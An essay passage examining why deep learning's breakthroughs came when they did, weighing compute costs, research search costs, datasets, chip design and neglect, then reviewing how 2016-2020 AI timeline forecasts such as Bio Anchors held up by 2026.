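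Go provides some good evidence for this. Forcing a network to treat mirror-image positions alike helped small networks but made AlphaGo's large ones worse. AlphaGo Zero took less than a day to overtake a network trained on human games.

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. He thought that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the network's design, and they collect and label its training images. Brooks concluded that deep learning had moved human ingenuity to other parts of the work instead of removing it. Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson* reports a similar argument from Shimon Whiteson of Oxford, that convolution and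 the recurrence in LSTMs are both human knowledge that researchers built in successfully.

Sutton had already allowed for convolution, so he and Brooks disagree partly about how much it matters. The experiments suggest that it mattered a lot at the time. Around 2011, fully connected networks misclassified about half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, while the best single convolutional networks misclassified about a fifth, though the two groups used different amounts of computing. In the 1994 Go experiments, convolution and more detailed training targets together cut the computation at least 18-fold. A network without convolution might have caught up eventually, but much later. Sutton's argument is more useful for predicting which kind of method will win than for predicting when someone will invent it. He acknowledges that cheap computing helped only once someone had found a good way to use it.

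BlueGene/L, the world's fastest computer in 2005, is a bigger problem for the view that the necessary computing power did not exist. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight calculated that it would have taken about 41 days to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Training GPT-2 took very roughly 10^21 operations, and BlueGene/L could do 2.8 × 10^14 per second. Even at a hundredth of that speed, to allow for the difficulty of dividing the work among its processors, BlueGene/L could have trained AlexNet in two days. But it cost $290 million and belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, while Krizhevsky used two graphics cards in his bedroom.

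### Experiments were too expensive

Nobody asked for time on BlueGene/L to train a large neural network because nobody knew what to train or whether it would work. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft from his 2019 newsletter, gwern calls this a Catch-22. With the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive prototypes on the supercomputers of the time, which would have justified more investment. But they could find those techniques only by building many prototypes that failed, and no one would pay for that on a supercomputer. Computing therefore had to become so cheap that people with almost no funding could afford the failures.

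A simple calculation shows how long this could take. Suppose one training run takes C operations, each operation costs p, and researchers need N runs to find a method that works. Using the method costs C × p once they know it, but finding it costs N × C × p. If prices fall tenfold every four years, the search becomes affordable this many years after the first single run does:

4 × log₁₀(N)

The delay is 12 years for a search of 1,000 runs. Krizhevsky had time for about 65 runs of AlexNet in his year of tuning, which corresponds to a delay of about seven years. Researchers can shorten the search by testing ideas on small networks, but this fails for ideas that help only large ones. For example, residual connections made almost no difference to accuracy in networks with 18 layers.

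An algorithmic advance can therefore depend on compute indirectly. Dropout would have run on the Sun workstation of 1989, and an ablation at fixed compute rightly counts its benefit as a gain from a better method, but falling compute prices may still be why someone found it. In MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026), Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson make the same argument for AI in general. They think more computing power would have led to the missing algorithms sooner, because good results show researchers which directions are promising and attract more people and money.

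One can tell this explanation from the first by comparing when a laboratory could first have carried out the final training run with when the result appeared. These dates should be close together if raw computing power was the obstacle. If the search was the obstacle, the result should have appeared several years later, using a method that differs in important details from the original one.

| Result | Final training run feasible | Result published | Gap |
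|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 2010 | 2012 | 1–2 years |
| First Atari system | about 2005 | 2013 | 8 years |
| LSTM speech record | about 2001 | 2013 | 12 years |

AlexNet fits the first explanation, though it also had to wait for ImageNet. The Atari and speech results fit gwern's explanation better, because DeepMind's Atari system needed experience replay to work well and the LSTM speech system needed extra layers and a new training method. The dates are rough, and other obstacles could have caused the gaps. For instance, the Atari test environment did not exist until 2012.

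Long computing times can't explain every delay, however. Training an end-to-end memory network on a set of questions would have taken a few minutes on a 1997 machine, so a researcher could have tried a thousand versions in several days. Training a deep network to read digits, with properly scaled starting weights, would have taken two and a half hours. Momentum, which later helped deep networks so much, dates from 1964.

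gwern's answer is that neural networks were in an "epistemic trap". A very general method does worst when computers are slow, so it loses to specialised methods and attracts little research. Its poor record then discourages people from trying it again, even after the cost has fallen. Eventually computing becomes so cheap that a single GPU is enough to produce results nobody can ignore. This explains the neglect of cheap experiments, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since either high costs or a lack of interest can now account for any delay.

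gwern goes further and says that no earlier success was possible. In his view, convolution in the 1970s or backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference. For the 1950s this is probably true, but for the 1990s it is too strong. Karpathy's newer methods removed 60% of the 1989 digit reader's mistakes on hardware that LeCun's group already had.

dynomight's thought experiment also suggests that a small amount of knowledge could have made a large difference. Suppose civilisation collapses, and its descendants rebuild the computers of 2005. They remember only that 10^21 operations and a huge amount of text are enough to train a useful text generator. dynomight thinks they would probably build one earlier than we did. They would still have to find the method, but they would know that the search was worth paying for, as the United States did when it decided to go to the Moon.

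### The data did not exist

In his 2016 essay for Edge, Wissner-Gross compared the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six famous results.

| Result | Algorithm | Age | Dataset | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 years |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
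| Google translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
| Watson, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| Atari, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Atari test environment | 2 |

On average, the breakthroughs came 18.2 years after the algorithms and 2.7 years after the datasets. Wissner-Gross suggested that the necessary algorithms have often already been published, but a large, high-quality dataset is missing. If so, creating datasets could lead to breakthroughs ten times faster than working on algorithms alone.

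But he dated most of the algorithms from early predecessors and Watson's data from its latest update. Two of Watson's sources, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, were ten and forty years old in 2011. Dating GoogLeNet's method from AlexNet and the 2015 Atari method from DeepMind's first version instead would make both algorithms two years old, no older than their datasets.

Some of the datasets also may not have been decisive. Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory to massive search and says learning played little part in it. The Atari environment is a simulator, so a program can generate as much data from it as computing power allows.

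Even with consistent dates, the comparison would favour inputs that people renew often. Most of these systems probably ran on computers less than five years old, so the same reasoning would show that hardware was the limit. People also build datasets for problems that look nearly solvable, which shortens the gap even if the dataset was not the main obstacle. And a list of successes leaves out large datasets that produced no advances for years.

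Several results covered earlier used older data. An LSTM set its 2013 speech record on the TIMIT recordings, which were about twenty years old. Cireşan's group set its 2010 digit record on MNIST, which dates from the 1990s. Sutskever and Nair had plenty of professional Go games in 2008, seven years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

A lack of data did hold back image recognition, though. Cireşan's group had the GPUs and the networks by 2011 but worked mostly with small datasets, while Krizhevsky had ImageNet. In an undated abstract for the talk *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton gave two reasons why deep networks had fallen out of favour: too little labelled data and the difficulty of setting the weights well. He didn't mention slow computers, which he later put second on his list. At the time he was recommending pretraining, which addresses both of the problems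 he named. He seems to have changed his diagnosis as the solution changed, so explanations from the people involved need some caution too.

Text was less scarce. A reader of dynomight's essay doubted that the 40 gigabytes of text used for GPT-2, roughly 10 billion tokens, would have been available in 2005. But Wissner-Gross's own table shows that Google had 180 times as much text that year, though it may have been of lower quality.

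Brown and Fogelson add that large datasets depend on hardware. Nobody could have collected text on this scale before many people owned cheap computers and used the internet. ImageNet similarly depended on web images and an online labour market. This makes it hard to treat data as a completely separate cause of the delay.

### The chips did not suit the networks

Two computers that do the same number of operations per second can differ greatly in how well they run a neural network. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the "lost decades" of neural networks.

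An ordinary processor (CPU) receives data from memory through a narrow channel. If a fully connected network handles one example at a time, it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per forward pass. The processor must therefore fetch a new weight for every two operations and spends much of its time waiting. A GPU has a wider channel to memory.

According to Hooker, nobody sold a better chip for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s partly because general-purpose processors improved so quickly that a specialised design could soon lose its advantage. Neural networks also had no consumer market to pay for a new chip, which now takes two to three years to develop and typically costs $30 million to $80 million. Several specialised machines were built, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but she argues that most suited logic programming better. The programming languages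 LISP and Prolog, which dominated AI until the mid-1990s, also favoured logic. Hooker calls it a fluke that video games finally paid for the chips neural networks needed.

She compares two systems that learned to recognise cats. Google's 2012 system used 16,000 CPU cores. By her account, another group did the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The comparison shows how much the choice of chip mattered, but also that CPUs could do the job if someone paid for enough of them.

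Cireşan's group credited GPU code with a 50- to 100-fold speedup, which equals seven to eight years of progress at a tenfold improvement every four years. Unsuitable chips can therefore explain about a third of AlexNet's 23-year delay, and the general slowness of computers explains more.

One of Hooker's examples weakens her case. She lists the Ring Array Processor of 1989 among the machines designed for logic programming, but Nelson Morgan's group built it for neural networks and used it for speech recognition. The group got good results, yet suitable hardware in one laboratory was not enough to change the field.

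Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her theory is easier to test on designs that compete on the same chips. Capsule networks, a 2017 alternative to convolutional networks, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Part of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is that it makes better use of a GPU. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also shape hardware, and Google designed the TPU after neural networks had proved useful. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the hardware lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well.

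### Too few people believed in neural networks

The four explanations so far concern practical obstacles, but neural networks were also unpopular. According to the slides for Hinton's lecture *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, people in machine learning had largely given up on backpropagation by the 1990s. Schmidhuber says reviewers rejected the first LSTM paper in 1995. If more researchers had taken neural networks seriously, someone might have tried scaled starting weights or attention much earlier. Unpopularity best explains the delay of methods that needed only small experiments.

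Lack of interest in neural networks explains AlexNet's timing less well. LeCun's group had enthusiasm, the backing of a large company and, by 1989, a working digit reader. Schmidhuber's group never gave up on neural networks either. But neither group could have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the 1990s.

More money could have partly made up for the lack of belief in these ideas, since a budget 100 times larger buys as much computing as eight years of falling prices. Epoch AI calculates that 16 million of the GPUs that Krizhevsky used could have trained a model the size of GPT-4 in three months in 2012. At about $300 each, they would have cost almost $5 billion. Brown and Fogelson estimate that a similar amount of computing would have cost $12 billion on Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012. They estimate that the same training would have cost $9 billion trillion in 1946 on ENIAC,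 the first programmable electronic general-purpose computer. That is about 70 million times the world's current annual output. More funding could have brought the results of the 2010s forward by some years, but it could not have made up for several decades of hardware progress.

### Modern networks on old computers

In 2026 a programmer trained a Transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer from the 1970s. dbrll's *ATTN/11* describes a network with one layer and 1,216 weights that learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits. It fits in 32 kilobytes of memory and reached 100% accuracy after five and a half minutes. By a rough count, training took 20 million operations, about 20 billion times fewer than AlexNet's.

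The first version needed 1,500 training steps, which would have taken about six and a half hours on the real machine. Setting a separate step size for each type of layer reduced this to 600 steps and two and a half hours. Most of the remaining improvement came from rewriting the program in assembly language, using whole-number arithmetic and lookup tables instead of calculating exponentials. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports that an IBM computer from the 1960s also trained the network, but dbrll only estimates that training on that machine might take a whole week.

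The demonstration proves that a computer of the 1970s could train a Transformer. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have invented one then. dbrll knew the design in advance, chose a task well suited to attention, tested the arithmetic on a modern computer and had help from AI tools. An inventor in the 1970s would have started with something like the six-hour version, on a machine shared with other users, without knowing whether the design could work. If it had worked, the inventor would have had a program that reversed eight digits, which any programmer could already write in a few lines.

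Other demonstrations only run a network, which takes far less computation than training one. According to Feedbagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, a home computer from 1982 takes about a minute to produce each token. In an online argument about a model with 300,000 weights running on a Pentium II, a processor from 1997, a commenter named alganet compared such projects to building a small jet engine in a garage today and concluding that early aviation had lacked only ideas. Alganet asked how anyone would have trained the model in 1997. Another commenter, rahen, replied that a Cray supercomputer or a good workstation could have done it.

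rahen is right about the arithmetic. With 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio today, training takes about 11 trillion operations, or 30 hours on a 1997 machine. But that is close to the scale at which the lines fitted by Gundlach's group, extended far below their data, show no difference between a Transformer and an LSTM. A researcher who had trained this model in 1997 might well have concluded that the new design was no better than the LSTM published that year.

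## What forecasters concluded, and how it turned out

Around 2016, several forecasters used the record of deep learning to estimate how soon AI might match people at most kinds of work. They agreed on most of the facts, but their forecasts differed because they disagreed about whether hardware, new methods or the generality of those methods would matter most for future progress.

### A few breakthroughs or many

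Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" by May 2036 at at least 10%. He counted AI as transformative if it met any of three conditions. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that transforms the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It could do the work that accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs or wages, at roughly the cost of human labor. Or it could be the technology that drives a change that large, for example in surveillance or weapons.

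Karnofsky's argument depended more on how many separate ideas AI still needed than on how fast it was improving. Progress would be slow if reading papers, choosing research questions and designing experiments each required their own kind of algorithm, but it could be fast if a few general methods covered most of them. He thought older AI research fitted the first possibility and deep learning was evidence for the second. His advisers and three other researchers listed unsolved problems, none of which clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. He concluded that one to three more advances as general as deep learning might be enough.

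No AI system had met any of his three conditions by December 2026, but the forecast has almost ten years left. A claim of "at least 10%" is also hard to refute with a single outcome. His reasoning is easier to check and has held up fairly well. He named unsupervised learning, or learning from data without labels, as a problem that might slow the field dramatically. Language models have since learned a great deal by predicting the next word of unlabelled text. He was also right that a general method could spread across many tasks. But he expected new ideas on the scale of deep learning, and most of the progress since has come from deep learning itself, with far more computing power.

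### Ten years without human-level AI

Muehlhauser used a stricter test. A machine would have to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He "confidently" predicted that no such machine would exist within ten years.

The ten years ended in 2026, and he was right. Many of the listed occupations involve physical work that no machine can do, and AI also fell short in some office jobs. In January 2026 Cotra, a forecaster who had worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote that AI research would "basically grind to a halt" if a company replaced its technical staff with AI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists AI's difficulty running a business among the year's evidence.

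However, this success is only weak evidence for his view of hardware. He based the ten-year bound mostly on intuition about what AI still lacked, such as long-term memory and planning at several levels of detail. His 70% interval for the arrival of human-level AI ran from about 10 to 120 years, so the outcome is consistent with many different accounts of past progress.

He gave hardware trends very little weight, which looks like a mistake now that growth in compute has driven so much of the progress. But he was criticising only their use to predict when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become affordable, based on estimates of how much computation the brain does. The dates he collected ranged from "already" to 2087. He was right to distrust them, since computers have passed several of the estimates without matching human abilities.

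After 2016, hardware prices alone would still have been a poor guide to training compute. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) reports that spending on training was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while computation per dollar was growing by 35% to 60% a year. Over ten years, those rates would multiply spending by about 9,500 and computation per dollar by only 20 to 110.

### A sceptical view from January 2017

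A third interpretation attributed most of the progress to hardware. In games, exponential growth in data and computing power had produced steady gains in playing strength, both with and without deep learning. On this view, deep learning mattered because it let many kinds of tasks benefit from Moore's law. Only image and speech recognition showed a clear jump above the earlier trend.

Language seemed to show no such jump. Neural networks had not clearly raised translation scores, and the best systems for solving analogies or recognising paraphrases did not use deep learning. This suggested that deep learning suited sensory data such as pictures and sounds, but perhaps not concepts and symbols. There was therefore no sign that the algorithms of the time would soon lead to general AI.

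The account of games fits the evidence from AlphaGo, where adding processors produced smaller and smaller gains. The account of translation was partly wrong about the history. It compared scores from different tests and languages, while human ratings showed a large improvement from Google's 2016 system.

The larger mistake was to treat weak results in language as evidence of what deep learning could do in principle. The claim that deep learning performs better with more computing power was right, and it applied to far more than games. Once the Transformer removed the need to process text one word at a time, language became the area where extra computing power helped most. Mathematics, which depends heavily on concepts and symbols, followed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous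 six months, during a wave of AI results.

### Forecasting from the brain's computation

In 2020 Open Philanthropy published a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, usually called "Bio Anchors", with compute as its main variable. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone would be able to afford it. Scott Alexander explains the method in *Biological Anchors* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

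The calculation starts with the brain, which may do about 10^15 operations per second. Cotra assumed that a comparable network would need about 10^16 operations per second and have around 10^15 weights. The compute needed to train it depends on the "horizon", the time it takes to learn whether an attempt has succeeded, which might be minutes for writing a sentence and years for starting a company. Each step from minutes to hours to years multiplies the training compute by about a thousand.

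Cotra added three more estimates, based on the computation a person's brain does while they grow up, all the computation by animal nervous systems throughout evolution, and a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She then weighted each estimate and gave it its own rate of algorithmic progress, as Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) and its comments describe.

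| Basis of the estimate | Weight | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Time for better methods to halve this | Largest saving allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human childhood | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
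| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% allowed for all six estimates being too low. Cotra assumed the cost of an operation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this amount would double every two years afterwards. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

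Cotra based her halving times on Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the computing power needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three and a half years, because researchers can work directly on improving an image benchmark but not on reducing the computing power needed for a transformative AI. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and described her estimates as still very much in flux.

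### The objection that methods change

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the builders of human-level AI would look for a method that uses computing power differently, rather than use the methods of 2020 at a lower price. In his view, if AI arrived in 2040, it would come from a method nobody knew in 2021. A known method might be enough if AI arrived in 2025, but the forecasting model would then have been wrong anyway.

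In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on the growth of computing power. By 2008 computers had reached the speed he specified, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky also used past results to test Cotra's estimate that better methods halve the compute needed every two to three years. If it were right, methods from before the Transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and the Go methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its compute.

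Later measurements support him on the first example, putting the Transformer's gain over recurrent networks at roughly 60- to 80-fold at 2017 scale, far above 2. For Go, AlphaGo gained about 54 rating points for each doubling of hardware beyond eight GPUs. At that rate, Crazy Stone, the best earlier program, would have needed about 22 doublings, or several million times its own computing power, to make up its 1,211-point deficit. Even 16 times AlphaGo's hardware would probably have left it far behind.

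Cotra replied in a comment that this misread her definition. Her "compute requirement" for a given year assumes a strong team with two to five years and a practically unlimited budget, so the team can invent new methods. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more compute. This answers the objection to her definition, but it also means the 16-month figure is weak evidence for the quantity she wanted to forecast, because it measures how efficient published networks had become rather than what a well-funded team could have invented.

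Other commenters on Yudkowsky's essay defended the focus on compute. Carl Shulman argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, and that more compute had led researchers to better algorithms. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with compute only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly extend the range over which more compute helps. If so, a forecast based on compute can still hold when the method changes, because the next method tends to appear when there is enough compute to make it useful.

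Paul Christiano's figures for chess show why both sides could cite the past as evidence. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have made that compute more than a thousand times cheaper. Hardware therefore mattered more for matching the 1995 winner, but algorithms mattered more for reaching the playing strength of 2015, which the 1995 algorithms could not realistically have reached on any amount of hardware.

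In a reply that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Karnofsky said a new approach to AI was quite possible. But deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade, and he saw no reason to be confident that something else would replace it by 2040.

### One large change, then scale

The largest change of method after 2016 was the Transformer, which appeared in 2017, too late for the forecasts of 2016 and January 2017 to take into account. It is a good example of the kind of change Yudkowsky described in his argument with Cotra, but it cannot count as a successful prediction, because he made his prediction four years later.

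Training compute then grew enormously. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 operations, roughly 200,000 times as many as AlexNet. Developers also made many smaller improvements, such as better balancing network size against the amount of training text. Yudkowsky had mentioned mixture-of-experts models as an example of a method that might reduce the compute needed for training. He did not expect much from them, but they did save compute.

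Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that no change big enough to upset Cotra's framework had occurred by February 2026. Alexander noted one departure from the trend around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computing before answering (test-time compute). He thought it was too small to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas training compute had grown about a hundredfold between earlier generations, and infers that much of the improvement must have come from test-time compute (also called inference scaling). This is a new way of using computing power, as Yudkowsky had predicted, though the essay admits that it was a smaller change than the move from recurrent networks to Transformers.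 One commenter objected that very long computations soon cost more than hiring a person, which limits how far the method can go. The later 80,000 Hours review also lists inference scaling as less important than people had believed.

Yudkowsky seems to have been partly right about this. The method changed how models use compute, but it extended the Transformer instead of replacing it. Karnofsky expected deep learning to keep its lead, and so far it has.

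### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

Cotra's forecast has not strictly failed, because her median date for transformative AI was 2052 and she gave only a 10% chance by 2031. But most forecasters, including Cotra, now expect it much earlier. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040.

Alexander attributes the error mainly to underestimating algorithmic progress. He draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data to check Cotra's model and a 2023 successor by her colleague Tom Davidson. The models assumed that better methods would make compute about 1.3 times as effective each year, but the measured figure was 3. Combined with the growth in computing, this meant effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* gives a larger gap for Davidson's model, about 12-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

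If transformative AI needs 10^33 operations with 2020 methods, and effective compute starts from GPT-3's 10^23, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches that level in 18 years and growth of 10.7-fold in just under 10. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 11 years, and correcting only the growth of computing power gives 15. Cotra's median was later than any of these because she gave weight to much higher requirements and expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

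The error came partly from the historical rate she used and partly from how she applied it. That rate, a halving every 16 months, is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, using it accounts for about 70% of the gap between 1.3 and 3, and her decision to lower it for a broader task accounts for the rest. Alexander blames the low rate on AlexNet's performance being an easy target, but Erdil and Besiroglu's results show that this can be only part of the explanation.

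The corrected figure is also uncertain. Estimates like 3-fold a year rely on formulas that some researchers dispute, and the Transformer's advantage over older networks seems to grow with compute. If it does, heavy spending on training raised the measured rate of algorithmic progress, and Cotra's error about spending explains part of the error about methods.

Cotra based some parts of the model on evidence from outside deep learning. To estimate how efficient AI was compared with the brain, she used comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they could not show how good the algorithms of 2020 were.

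Alexander's view that one wrong number ruined the forecast is also too simple. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, new growth rates moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. A new estimate that existing systems could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks moved it to 2032 on its own, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. The 2.5% estimate was hard to support with data, but it reduced the compute needed for full automation by a factor of about 5,000. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten adds that Cotra's revision changed about five things, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

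An earlier test had made the model look less sensitive to its inputs than it was. In 2022 Alexander changed several inputs at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He had assumed faster algorithmic progress, but also that hardware prices would fall more slowly and companies would spend less. Those last two changes pushed the date back and hid the effect of better algorithms.

Later models still used effective compute but changed other assumptions. Davidson's report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, made the rates of improvement in algorithms and hardware depend on research spending instead of assuming steady improvement. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026) describes a model that estimates the compute needed to automate coding from the length of the tasks AI can already complete, instead of from biology.

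Measured trends like these are useful but noisy. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The evaluation group METR then reported up to 27 hours in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). The January forecast may have been more accurate than the revised one, although METR had switched to new, harder tasks, so the results are not directly comparable.

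### Who was closer

In late 2025 Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had held badly mistaken views, including a median estimate of about 30 years until human-level AI, and had based its funding on them. He asked people who knew the organisation to contradict him. One commenter agreed that the 30-year figure fairly summarised its position around 2020. Others replied that its staff had deliberately funded work for the case where AI came sooner, and one cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was an important reason to make AI a priority.

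Yudkowsky's record is harder to score because he avoided giving dates. In 2017 he made a half-serious bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, and a remark he made in 2022 implied a date of about 2028. From these, one commenter judged that Yudkowsky would prove closer than Cotra only if AI capable of running the economy without people arrived before 2037, and gave that a 55% chance. Yudkowsky replied that he had mainly claimed that nobody knew the date, and that he had called Cotra's too late only because people expected him to say which way it was wrong.

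The evidence so far favours his view that AI would come sooner. He expected this either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better. Most of his argument concerned the second possibility, but forecasts have moved earlier mainly because deep learning succeeded quickly.
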